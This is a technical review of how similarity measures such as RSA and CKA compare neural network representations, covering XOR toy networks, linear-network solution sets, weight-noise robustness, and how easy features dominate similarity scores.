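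However, availability may not be fully separable from predictivity. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measured availability by how closely a feature matches the patterns that gradient descent learns fastest. On several image datasets, shortcut features had lower predictivity but higher availability by this measure. But their analysis of linear networks shows that these networks learn a pattern faster when a larger share of the training examples have it. A shortcut that accompanies the label in most examples is therefore more available partly because it is common.

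Two runs can therefore learn the same feature for reasons that have little to do with how well it predicts the label. If the same feature is easiest to extract in every run, all of them may learn it instead of a more predictive one.

### Similarity between runs

To compare the trained networks, Hermann and Lampinen gave them a new set of bit strings and computed RSA scores for the last hidden layer. Two networks trained with a fully predictive easy feature were much more similar to each other than two trained with an uninformative one. They plotted the scores for this task but did not give exact figures.

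Networks trained with intermediate predictivities fell in between, with a bias toward the easy feature. Hermann and Lampinen found much the same pattern when they used Euclidean instead of correlation distances, compared the tables by rank correlation, or replaced RSA with CKA. The choice of score is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Predictivity probably affects similarity mainly by determining which of the two features a network learns. The networks had to learn the XOR when the easy feature was uninformative, but could ignore it when the easy feature was fully predictive. Comparing these conditions therefore doesn't show that more predictive features themselves produce more consistent representations.

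The experiments with partly correlated visual features support this interpretation. RSA scores depended mainly on the target feature, even when a second feature was fairly strongly correlated with it and therefore predicted the label too. So a change in predictivity seems to affect RSA scores much less when it doesn't change what the network learns.

### Noise in the labels

The two conditions in the binary comparison differ in label noise as well as feature difficulty, a further problem that Hermann and Lampinen do not discuss. When only the hard feature is informative, it contradicts the label on about 10% of the training examples, or roughly 26 out of 256. Neither feature can explain these exceptions, so a network can fit them only by memorizing the particular strings. When the easy feature is fully predictive, there are no exceptions to memorize. The noise alone could therefore make networks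 less similar in the hard-feature condition.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) compared groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or randomly shuffled ones. All the networks in the shuffled group had the same wrong labels, so they were memorizing the same answers. Both groups were equally consistent in the early layers, but in later layers the memorizing networks were much less similar to each other than the networks with true labels were. The memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels.

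Completely random labels are an extreme case. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, randomized different fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that the networks' layers just before the output became less alike as the fraction rose. They measured similarity by how well an input's nearest neighbor in one network predicts its neighbors in the other. The networks started from the same weights but were trained on different images.

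Umar and Laio also derived the effect for two-layer linear networks that learn the same linear rule from separate noisy datasets. With $\alpha$ training examples per input dimension, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the correlation between the two learned representations is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}}.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. With three examples per dimension, the correlation is 0.91 at an SNR of 5 and 0.67 at an SNR of 1, and it approaches 1 as the noise disappears. Every network in this calculation is learning the same easy rule, so the lower agreement can't be explained by the feature's difficulty or by a choice between features.

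The contribution of noise in the binary task depends on how much the networks memorized the exceptions, which they had ample capacity to do. In Paren's experiments, feedforward networks often failed to learn noisy parity features because they overfitted the training set, while Transformers were less prone to overfitting. Hermann and Lampinen's networks were also feedforward, and their training sets were much smaller than Paren's.

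A fairer test would be to train some networks with only the easy feature informative and others with only the hard one, at a predictivity of 0.9 in both cases. The noise would then be equal, and any remaining gap in similarity would be due to the features. Hermann and Lampinen's design doesn't include this comparison, because the hard feature always has a predictivity of 0.9.

The labels in the visual tasks contained no noise, yet the representations of two texture networks were still less similar than those of two shape networks. Label noise therefore cannot be the only reason that scores differ between features. This result is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen's suggestion that networks can compute harder features, such as the XOR, in more ways.

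## Why networks can compute the same function with different representations

Hermann and Lampinen suggested that networks can compute harder features in more ways, and illustrated this in their paper's appendix with two tiny networks. Both compute the XOR of two bits perfectly, yet their distance tables are negatively correlated.

### Two ways to compute XOR

Each network computes the XOR of two bits, using two hidden neurons and an output that is a weighted sum of them. In the AND–OR network, one neuron is active when both bits are 1 and the other when at least one bit is 1. The output is OR minus AND, which equals 1 only when exactly one bit is 1. In the detector network, one neuron is active only for 10 and the other only for 01, the two inputs that make XOR true. The output is the sum of the two neurons.

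| Input | XOR | AND–OR network (AND, OR) | Detector network (10, 01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 01 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 10 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 11 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Four inputs make six pairs, so each network's distance table has six distinct entries. These are the squared distances:

| Inputs compared | AND–OR network | Detector network |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
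| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 |

The two distances in every row add up to 2. Whenever one network's distance is above average, the other's is below average by the same amount, so the correlation is exactly −1. With plain distances the 2s become 1.41, and the correlation is about −0.79. (The correlation distance, which Hermann and Lampinen used for their trained networks, is undefined here, because a pattern such as (0, 0) doesn't vary across neurons.)

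Linear CKA can't be negative, but it is also low. If $X$ holds the centered activations of the AND–OR network and $Y$ those of the detector network, then

$$\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2 = \tfrac14, \qquad \lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F = \lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F = \sqrt{\tfrac54}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1/4}{5/4} = 0.2.$$

The principal components explain the 0.2. In both networks, one component is the value of XOR, and it accounts for a third of the variance. The other component, with the remaining two thirds, tracks how many of the bits are 1 in the AND–OR network. In the detector network it tracks the first bit minus the second, which is uncorrelated with that count. Linear predictivity is therefore 1/3 in both directions.

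The two networks' representations differ in content as well as geometry. The AND–OR network's hidden activations distinguish 00 from 11 but not 01 from 10, and the detector network's do the reverse. No function, linear or nonlinear, can therefore recover one network's hidden activations from the other's.

Whether the two networks have the same features depends on which features are meant. Both compute XOR, but through different intermediate features. The low similarity scores correctly reflect that difference, but they are misleading about the feature that determines the output, which the networks share.

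The correlation of −1 exaggerates the disagreement because the test set has only one copy of each input. With many examples of all four inputs, a large share of the pairs have a distance of zero in both networks. This raises the correlation between squared distances to −1/7, or about −0.14, while CKA stays at 0.2. Both scores are still very low, even though the two networks always give the same output.

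### Why trained networks score above zero

If every trained network settled on one of these two solutions, many pairs of networks would score near zero or below. Hermann and Lampinen did not see this in their trained networks, and they think the reason is the width of the hidden layer. A very large hidden layer will probably contain some neurons of both kinds, though it may still favor one.

For example, suppose one network has three copies of each AND–OR neuron and one copy of each detector neuron, and another network has the reverse, so each has eight hidden neurons. CKA between them is 0.71 instead of 0.2. With many examples of each input, the correlation between squared distances is 0.5 instead of −0.14. So networks that mostly use different solutions can have a moderately high score, and networks with more even mixtures will score higher still. This example doesn't show whether trained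 networks contain these particular neurons, but one can test that by regression.

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to classify points scattered around four centers. In the XOR version of the task, the centers were the corners of a square and opposite corners shared a label. All the neurons learned to distinguish between inputs with the same label, as all four neurons in the toy example do (AND and OR both separate 00 from 11, and the two detectors both separate 01 from 10). No neuron could simply learn to separate the labels, because the average input is the same for both labels.

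In a related task, Alleman and colleagues found that training strengthens the preferences ReLU neurons get from their random starting weights. A ReLU neuron's weights update only on inputs that activate it, so training pushes them further toward those inputs. In a wide layer, the random preferences presumably cover all four inputs fairly evenly, so two wide layers would resemble each other even though no neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

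Depth probably raises the scores too. Hermann and Lampinen compared the last of four hidden layers, whereas the toy networks have only one hidden layer. When Alleman and colleagues trained networks with five or ten hidden layers on tasks that no linear layer can solve, the representations reflected the labels more and the inputs less in deeper layers. The value of XOR, which all successful networks represent, may therefore account for much more than a third of the variance in a late layer.

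### The weights that share one function

The XOR example shows only that alternatives exist. Braun and colleagues described all of them for a simpler kind of network, one with two linear layers. It multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by $W_2$ to get the output, $\hat y = W_2W_1x$. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but many pairs of matrices have the same product. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the replacement

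$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1}$$

leaves the output unchanged, which was the basis of Raghu and colleagues' argument for ignoring invertible maps. The inner product between the hidden activations for two inputs, however, becomes $x_i^{\mathsf T}W_1^{\mathsf T}Q^{\mathsf T}Q\,W_1x_j$. Unless $Q$ is a rotation, this usually changes the similarity table.

Two networks can copy the same two independent features, each with values of 1 and −1, from input to output using different hidden representations. One multiplies the first feature by 10 in the hidden layer and divides it by 10 at the output. The other does this to the second feature. The networks compute exactly the same function, but the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.02. Linear predictivity is 1, since a regression can undo the rescaling. Unlike those of the two XOR networks, these two networks' hidden layers contain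 the same information and differ only in how much of the variance comes from each feature.

Replacements by $Q$ cover every solution only if the input and output have the same number of dimensions and the task uses all of them. Otherwise there is even more freedom. Braun and colleagues show that the first-layer weights of any solution with the lowest possible training error have the form

$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^{\mathsf T} + \Gamma_1P_i + \Gamma_2P_u.$$

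The first term carries the information needed for the task. The columns of $V$ are the input directions that affect the correct output, the diagonal matrix $S$ gives the strength of each direction's effect, and $Q$ can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. The second term carries directions that vary in the training data but don't matter for the task (selected by $P_i$), and the third carries directions that never occur in the training data (selected by $P_u$). The matrix $\Gamma_2$ is arbitrary, and $\Gamma_1$ only has to satisfy a condition that ensures the second layer can cancel the irrelevant information before it reaches the output.

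To show how little a network's function constrains its hidden representations, Braun and colleagues trained a network on 16 living things and objects. Each item had a random input vector, and the network had to output the item's place in a hierarchy (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable). They found an error-free solution in which the table of hidden activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each item, forms a picture of an elephant when displayed as an image. The network's similarity table has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy.

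### Solutions with a fixed similarity table

For some solutions, the same function can't be computed with different representations. Braun and colleagues distinguish four sets of solutions that all have the lowest possible training error but differ in what else they minimize.

| Solutions | Also minimize | Similarity table |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost any |
| Least-squares | the size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | almost any |
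| Minimum representation-norm | the hidden activations plus the second-layer weights | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | the weights of both layers | fixed by the training data |

"Size" here means the sum of squared entries. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if its similarity table depends only on the training data, and task-agnostic if the table also depends on the network's particular weights.

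The feature-copying network shows why minimizing the weights determines the table of inner products. Each feature passes through two weights whose product must be 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both are 1. The squared weights add up to 4 when both features are left alone, and to about 102 when one feature is multiplied by 10. In general, the smallest weights divide the strength of each task-relevant direction equally between the two layers and are zero in all other directions. The hidden layer can then vary only by a rotation, which doesn't change the inner products. One argument that hard tasks make networks agree relies on a similar preference for simple solutions.

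The two minimum-norm sets generally have different tables. In the hierarchy task, the table of the minimum representation-norm solution matches the hierarchy, so items that are closer together in the hierarchy have higher similarity. The table of the minimum weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with the similarities between the input vectors. The two tables are the same when the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction.

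### Effects on RSA and linear predictivity

Braun and colleagues then measured how well the usual similarity scores identify networks that compute the same function. They moved networks at random through each set of solutions, changing the weights while keeping the training error at its minimum. Along the way, they compared hidden layers between networks with the same function and between networks with different functions.

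RSA scores involving a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the functions matched. Scores between two task-specific networks stayed constant because both tables are fixed. But a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network did not score a perfect match even when they computed the same function. So in this setting, an RSA score reflects similarity of function only if both networks come from the same minimum-norm set, which someone comparing two networks usually doesn't know.

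Linear predictivity was slightly higher, on average, between networks that computed the same function, but it depended more on whether their solutions were task-agnostic or task-specific. Task-agnostic networks predicted other networks well even when the functions differed, while task-specific networks predicted task-agnostic ones poorly even when the functions were the same.

The simulations used only four inputs, few enough for a regression on a task-agnostic layer to fit perfectly, but the result doesn't depend on the small number of inputs. A linear network's hidden activations are always linear functions of the input, so a layer that keeps every input direction can predict any other layer, whatever task each network performs. High predictivity may therefore show only that the predicting network discarded little information about the input.

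Two networks can also have identical hidden layers but compute different functions, because their second-layer weights can differ. This is compatible with the proof in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity but not the reverse, because that paper defines the terms differently. It calls two representations functionally similar if they preserve the same information about a task, and representationally similar if they preserve the same information for reconstructing the whole input. Identical hidden layers preserve the same information about every task, even if the networks use it differently. The papers agree that functional similarity doesn't guarantee representational similarity. For example, both XOR networks preserve the value of XOR, but each discards a different detail of the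 input that XOR doesn't depend on.

### A ReLU network with a rearranged hidden layer

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, even those with two layers, so Braun and colleagues used experiments. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting from small random weights. The network's similarity table showed clear blocks for the ten digits. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set.

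A network's confidence and its answers to new images could change even if its predicted digits stay the same, so Braun and colleagues also used changes that preserve the output exactly. One such change is to multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Another is to replace a neuron with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight. A third is to add neurons with random incoming weights and no outgoing weight. These added neurons don't affect the output, but they count toward a similarity score like any others. With changes of this sort, Braun and colleagues again produced a similarity table that didn't reflect the task.

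These experiments show that such networks exist, but not that training would find one. The elephant, for example, had to be produced deliberately. If separately trained networks have similar representations, something other than the function they compute must be limiting which representations they learn.

### Why noise in the weights matters

Two-layer linear networks can generalize just as well without orderly, task-specific representations, so selecting for good performance does not select for similar representations. The error on new data depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, and the hidden layer can change without changing the product. Braun and colleagues prove that, among the solutions to a training task, those with the lowest error on a second dataset include task-agnostic ones.

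Random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every input dimension raises the expected squared error by $\sigma^2\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, which again depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to input noise therefore favors the least-squares solutions, whose similarity tables can be almost anything.

Noise in the weights is different, because it enters between the two layers. An error in $W_2$ gets multiplied by the hidden activations, so it does more damage when they are large. An error in $W_1$ passes through $W_2$, so it does more damage when those weights are large. If every weight has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and there are $m$ outputs, the expected squared error rises by

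$$\sigma^2\left(m\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W_1x\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2\right)$$

plus a constant, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. This depends on the two layers separately. Up to an overall scale, Braun and colleagues show, only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize it, and those have a fixed similarity table. In the feature-copying example, multiplying one feature by 10 makes the network about 25 times as sensitive to small errors in its weights.

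Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in MNIST networks trained from eight random starts. They changed the networks without changing their outputs, by rescaling neurons, adding useless ones or duplicating existing ones. These changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights but not to noise in the inputs. Duplication did the least harm because the errors of the two copies partly average out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error.

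Two networks that are both as robust as possible to weight noise will have matching similarity tables if they learned the same task from the same data. Fluctuating synapses give a brain a reason to be this robust, but an artificial network has no such reason unless something in its training has the same effect.

### What gradient descent selects

Braun and colleagues' theorems describe which solutions exist and leave open which one a training method will reach. For idealized gradient descent with very small steps, the answer depends on the starting weights. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the case of two-layer linear networks that satisfy

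$$W_2^{\mathsf T}W_2 - W_1W_1^{\mathsf T} = \lambda I$$

at the start of training, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The number $\lambda$ measures how much larger the second layer's weights are than the first's, and training never changes it. If a task-relevant direction has strength $s$, the trained first layer represents it with a squared weight of $\sqrt{s^2+\lambda^2/4}-\lambda/2$.

For two directions with strengths 4 and 1, the squared weights are also in a ratio of 4 to 1 when $\lambda$ is 0. When $\lambda$ is −10, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, so the hidden layer mostly keeps the geometry of the inputs and hardly reflects the task. When $\lambda$ is 10, the ratio is about 14 to 1. All three networks compute the same function. In line with Braun and colleagues' result, the network with $\lambda = 0$ is the most robust to noise in the weights, and all three are equally sensitive to noise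 in the inputs.

Two networks with the same $\lambda$ end up with the same similarity table, even from different random starts. Dominé and colleagues also show that a standard method of drawing random weights approximately satisfies the condition in very wide networks. Separately trained networks may therefore have high similarity scores because they share a training recipe with the same balance between layers, and a different recipe could have led to the same function with a different table. The solution assumes whitened inputs and a hidden layer no wider than either the input or the output, so it is at best a guide to larger networks.

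Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes sizable steps based on small random batches of examples. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty on the size of the gradients for individual examples. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) works out the penalty's effect in deep linear networks. The hypothesis is that large models converge on the same representation. Most of the lowest-error solutions have representations that don't match each other, but the solutions that also minimize the penalty do match. In any two networks with such solutions, every layer of one has the same table of inner products between examples as every layer of the other, up to scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width, depth and starting weights, and even if one received a linearly transformed version of the other's inputs.

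This penalty is closely related to robustness to weight noise. In a two-layer linear network, the gradient for $W_2$ is the output error multiplied by the hidden activations, and the gradient for $W_1$ is the output error passed back through $W_2$, multiplied by the input. If the remaining errors are random and equally large in every output, the average squared gradient is proportional to the expression above for the damage from weight noise. SGD therefore favors the same solutions that weight noise would, even when no noise is added to the weights.

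Experiments with linear networks support this. In *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), two deep linear networks trained separately on randomly transformed MNIST images became aligned at every pair of layers. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which also covers nonlinear networks, reports clearly positive alignment between different networks.

Ziyin and Chuang list several conditions that break the perfect match. With infinitely small steps, the penalty vanishes and the starting weights matter again. The match also requires the remaining errors to be independent of the input. If a network fits every training example exactly, all the gradients are zero, so the penalty is the same for all such solutions. That could matter for networks large enough to memorize their training sets, such as Hermann and Lampinen's.

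Weight decay, a common technique that penalizes large weights, also breaks the match when the networks train on differently transformed inputs. Minimum weight-norm solutions have a fixed similarity table for a given dataset, but the table depends partly on the geometry of the inputs, so transforming them generally changes it. Two networks with weight decay can still match if they train on the same data.

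### Beyond linear networks

A linear network can't compute XOR, so these proofs don't apply to the hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's task. In nonlinear networks, the type of neuron also affects the representation. Alleman and colleagues compared ReLU neurons with tanh neurons, whose activations level off in both directions. On an easier version of their four-center task, both learned the labels well, but the tanh networks' hidden layers mostly reflected the labels, while the ReLU networks' hidden layers kept much more of the inputs' geometry. The researchers found the same tendency in convolutional networks trained on photographs.

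For the last layer of many nonlinear networks, the function does constrain the representation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers networks that turn their final activations into probabilities for a set of labels, as image classifiers and language models do. If two such networks assign exactly the same probabilities to every label for every input, an invertible linear map converts one network's final activations into the other's. Linear predictivity would then be perfect, though RSA and CKA could still be low.

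The theorem requires more labels than neurons in the final layer, and the activations must use every dimension. Language models have enough labels, with tens of thousands of possible next tokens and a few thousand dimensions. The XOR networks have only two labels for two hidden neurons, so they can agree on every output without their representations being linearly related.

However, the guarantee does not hold when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of networks that both cluster inputs by label but arrange the clusters differently. Scaling up the output weights makes both networks more confident in the same labels, and the difference between their probabilities shrinks toward zero. In one example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of that difference, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the best-matching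 directions in the two final layers never exceeded 0.001. A confident classifier assigns almost no probability to the wrong labels, so its outputs carry little information about how it arranges the clusters for those labels.

They found a milder case in practice. Two ResNet-18 networks, each with only two neurons in the final layer, were trained separately on CIFAR-10 and had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. In one network the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other it lay between automobiles and horses. The average correlation between their final layers was 0.55. But the divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the networks performed similarly but did not compute nearly the same function. Two dimensions is also unusually few for ten classes.

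In a separate experiment on synthetic data with two-dimensional inputs, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from 20 random starts at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer. The wider networks had more similar final representations. All of these results concern the final layer. No comparable theorem exists for the earlier layers of a nonlinear network, which researchers often compare.

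## How easy features dominate a similarity score

Most trained networks compute more than one feature of their inputs, so a similarity score covers several features at once. In their binary task, Hermann and Lampinen also trained a multi-task network with one output for the easy linear feature and another for the hard XOR feature. They compared it with networks that had learned only the easy feature and with networks that had to rely on the hard one.

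The multi-task network was very similar to the easy-only networks and much less similar to the hard-only ones, even though it has one feature in common with each. RSA with correlation distances, RSA with Euclidean distances and CKA all gave this pattern. Someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude, wrongly, that the multi-task network had not learned the XOR.

Untrained networks were also more similar to the easy-only networks than to the hard-only ones, although they had learned neither feature.

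### Two features in one layer

To see how this can happen, suppose a layer stores the easy feature along one direction and the hard feature along a perpendicular direction, and nothing else affects its activations. The features are binary and independent, and each is true for half the inputs. Let $A$ be the variance due to the easy feature and $B$ the variance due to the hard one, with subscripts identifying the network.

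The formula that Kornblith and colleagues derived for linear CKA adds up the agreement between every pair of principal components, weighted by their variances. Here each network has two components, one per feature. The easy components of the two networks have a correlation of 1, because both sort the inputs by the same feature, and so do the hard components. An easy component and a hard component have a correlation of 0. Only two terms remain in the numerator:

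$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{A_1A_2 + B_1B_2}{\sqrt{(A_1^2+B_1^2)(A_2^2+B_2^2)}}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors $(A_1, B_1)$ and $(A_2, B_2)$, so it depends only on the ratio of the two variances within each network.

Suppose the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one in the multi-task network, so $A_1 = 10$ and $B_1 = 1$. This network's similarity score is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.995, with an easy-only network ($B_2 = 0$) and $1/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.10, with a hard-only network ($A_2 = 0$). The table gives the scores for other ratios.

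| Easy to hard variance in the two-feature network | Hard feature's share of the variance | CKA with an easy-only network | CKA with a hard-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 5 to 1 | 17% | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The multi-task network is halfway between the others only if its two features have equal variance. The score quickly becomes lopsided as the variances diverge, because its denominator squares them. When the easy feature has 10 times the variance of the hard one, the hard feature accounts for 9% of the total variance but lowers the score with the easy-only network by only 0.005. For most purposes, people would treat the resulting 0.995 as 1, even though the easy-only network lacks the hard feature entirely.

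RSA with squared Euclidean distances gives the same values when there are many inputs. With plain Euclidean distances, the scores at 10 to 1 are 0.97 and 0.20. These are less extreme because the square root shrinks large distances more than small ones.

Under linear predictivity, the easy-only network predicts 91% of the two-feature network's variance, and the hard-only network predicts 9%. In the other direction, the two-feature network predicts both other networks perfectly. A researcher who ran the regression only in the first direction would therefore miss the shared hard feature.

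*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a similar effect in synthetic data. Adding a little noise outside the directions that held 90% of the variance left CKA above 0.999, while deleting the largest component changed CKA a lot. Adding more noise did lower the score.

### How much variance each feature gets

The ratio of 10 to 1 is close to what Lampinen and colleagues found in trained networks. Their feedforward networks had the same four hidden layers as Hermann and Lampinen's, but were trained on 4,096 examples instead of 256 and had a separate output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one bit, copied to four inputs. The hard feature was whether the number of 1s among four other bits was odd, a harder version of XOR. The remaining inputs were irrelevant.

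These networks reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples for both features. Each feature also plays the same role in the last hidden layer, where a single linear output depends on it. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%, according to *Representation biases*, a 2025 discussion of the results by Lampinen and colleagues.

Neither feature accounts for the remaining 45% or so of the variance, and the effect of that variance on CKA depends on how concentrated it is. If it were spread evenly over 45 other directions, the score with a pure easy-only network would be 0.986, hardly lower than before, but if it all lay along one direction, the score would be 0.74. One large feature can therefore still dominate the score when the rest of the variance comes from many small sources.

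The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and it could be decoded with at least 98% accuracy even before training. This head start does not fully explain the easy feature's share of the variance, because its variance kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, and grew fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving most rapidly. When Lampinen and colleagues examined the 64 neurons of one network individually, they found that the neurons that ended up carrying the most information about the hard feature had mostly carried a lot about the easy feature from the start. As these neurons came to encode the hard feature, their response to the easy feature grew too. Learning the hard feature therefore made the representation even more similar to that of a network that had learned only the easy one.

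Any method that keeps only the largest directions is likely to miss the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced a network's last hidden layer to its top two principal components, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature remained at chance until they kept at least four components. In networks that also had to output more easy features, each additional one pushed the hard feature down by about one component.

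Poorer learning can't explain the low variance in the results above, since accuracy was perfect on both features. Lampinen and colleagues also trained Transformers to classify strings of nested brackets by features such as maximum nesting depth, and these networks did not always generalize perfectly. Across 32 runs, a network's accuracy on a feature had no clear relation to the variance that the feature explained. But accuracy on each feature varied little, so the comparison might have missed a modest relation.

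### The low-variance feature still controls the output

Decodability and variance explained are both correlational, so a feature could score high on either measure without the network using it. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether one of their feedforward networks used its features by changing its activations. For each feature, they subtracted the activation pattern their regression predicted when the feature was absent from the pattern it predicted when the feature was present. They then added positive or negative multiples of this difference to the last hidden layer's activations and recorded the network's answers.

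Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about the easy feature on every test input without changing any of its answers about the hard one. Moving them along the hard feature's direction flipped every answer about the hard feature, and affected the easy one only when the change was extremely large. The hard feature's direction, with about 5% of the variance, was therefore enough to control one of the network's two outputs.

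Flipping the hard feature took a smaller change because its variance is lower, so the activations for "present" and "absent" are closer together. With a variance ratio of 10 to 1, the two groups are about 3.2 times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one. The output weights can make up for this difference, as in the feature-copying networks, but a similarity score computed from the hidden layer does not include them.

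### Networks that compute the same hard features

In the two-feature formula, two networks that compute only the hard feature get a perfect score, but trained networks score far lower. Lampinen and colleagues trained feedforward networks on different pairs of features, five networks for each pair, and compared all the networks using RSA. If the scores reflected shared computations, networks trained on the same two features would be the most similar, followed by networks with one feature in common.

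Two networks that computed the same two odd-or-even features were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed two simple linear features. According to the 2025 paper, the easy linear features came from the same input bits as the hard odd-or-even ones. The result was much the same with cosine instead of Euclidean distances, and with rank instead of Pearson correlation.

Two networks trained on the same task can both be more similar to a third network trained on a different task than to each other. This can happen when each of the two has a lot of variance that no other network shares. Suppose two hard-feature networks each have 3 units of variance from the same input bit, 1 unit from the hard feature, and 4 units along a direction unique to that network. The CKA between them is (9 + 1)/26, or 0.38. A network that stores only the input bit scores $3/\sqrt{26}$, or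 0.59, with either of them. The first score is lower because unshared variance in both networks reduces it, while only one network has unshared variance in the second comparison.

These numbers are invented, but trained networks could produce the same effect, since they retain information about single input bits and different networks can encode the same hard feature in ways that don't match.

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem because they often judge a model of the brain against a "noise ceiling", which is how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. A model can reach this ceiling, and so seem complete, while missing important computation. In the comparison above, a network that computed only easy features matched the hard-feature networks better than they matched each other, so it would have passed such a test without being able to do either hard task. The 2025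 paper argues that part of what looks like noise between individuals may be important computation that each brain represents in its own way. It is unknown whether brains favor easy features as these networks do, since brains presumably learn by different rules and have to save energy.

### Why easy features get more variance

An easy feature is both simpler to compute and learned earlier, and either could explain why it has more variance. Lampinen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then adding the easy one. The hard feature had more variance at first, but the easy feature overtook it soon after its training began. At the end, the easy feature still had more variance, though the gap was somewhat narrower than when networks were trained on both features simultaneously. Training on the easy feature first made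 little difference, as expected, because networks learn it first anyway.

The rest of the gap might come from the number of ways a hard feature can be encoded. As the two tiny XOR networks showed, a layer can use a lot of variance to compute a feature, with only part of that variance tracking the feature's value.

To check this, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all the relevant inputs explain together. They gave each of the 16 possible patterns of four bits an indicator, which is 1 for inputs with that pattern and 0 for all others, and predicted the activations from these indicators. Any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of the indicators, so the regression captures every intermediate step that depends only on those bits, however nonlinear. It would miss steps that also depend on irrelevant inputs.

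When the networks learned both features at the same time, the easy feature still explained far more variance than all the hard feature's input patterns combined. When they had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's patterns explained slightly more variance. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learning order and the variety of encodings together explain the gap.

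This conclusion seems broadly right, but the regression on input patterns tends to overstate the variance due to the hard feature, because it also counts information about the four bits that is unrelated to computing their sum. Even in untrained networks, which had not learned to compute either feature, the patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did. Some of the variance that closes the gap may therefore be carried over from the input.

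Equally hard features can also differ in how much variance they explain. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, and made one feature at each difficulty true in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks again computed all four perfectly, but each rare feature explained less variance than the common feature of the same difficulty. The researchers suggest that common features get more updates during training, so the network learns them earlier.

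Part of this effect probably follows from feature frequency alone. A feature that is present with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. Lampinen and colleagues drew their test examples from the same distribution as their training examples, so a feature present in 10% of examples would explain only 36% as much variance as one present in 50%, even if the network separated "present" from "absent" by the same distance for both.

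Their Transformer experiments found two more factors that affect how much variance a feature explains. When the network had to report several features in sequence, those it reported earlier generally had more variance near the output. The number of possible answers also mattered. In networks that answered questions about English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis about language models trained on several languages, that the language of a text takes up a large part of the representation when it is both easy to recognize and useful for predicting the answer. Models that strongly separate languages in their representations tend to fail to recall in one language a fact they learned in another.

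### Exceptions

The easier feature does not always dominate. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image network, and both learned color first and shape last. In ordinary convolutional networks, color explained the most variance in the final pooling layer, and its lead was smaller in the layer before the output. In ResNets, color dominated only briefly, early in training, before shape overtook it by a wide margin.

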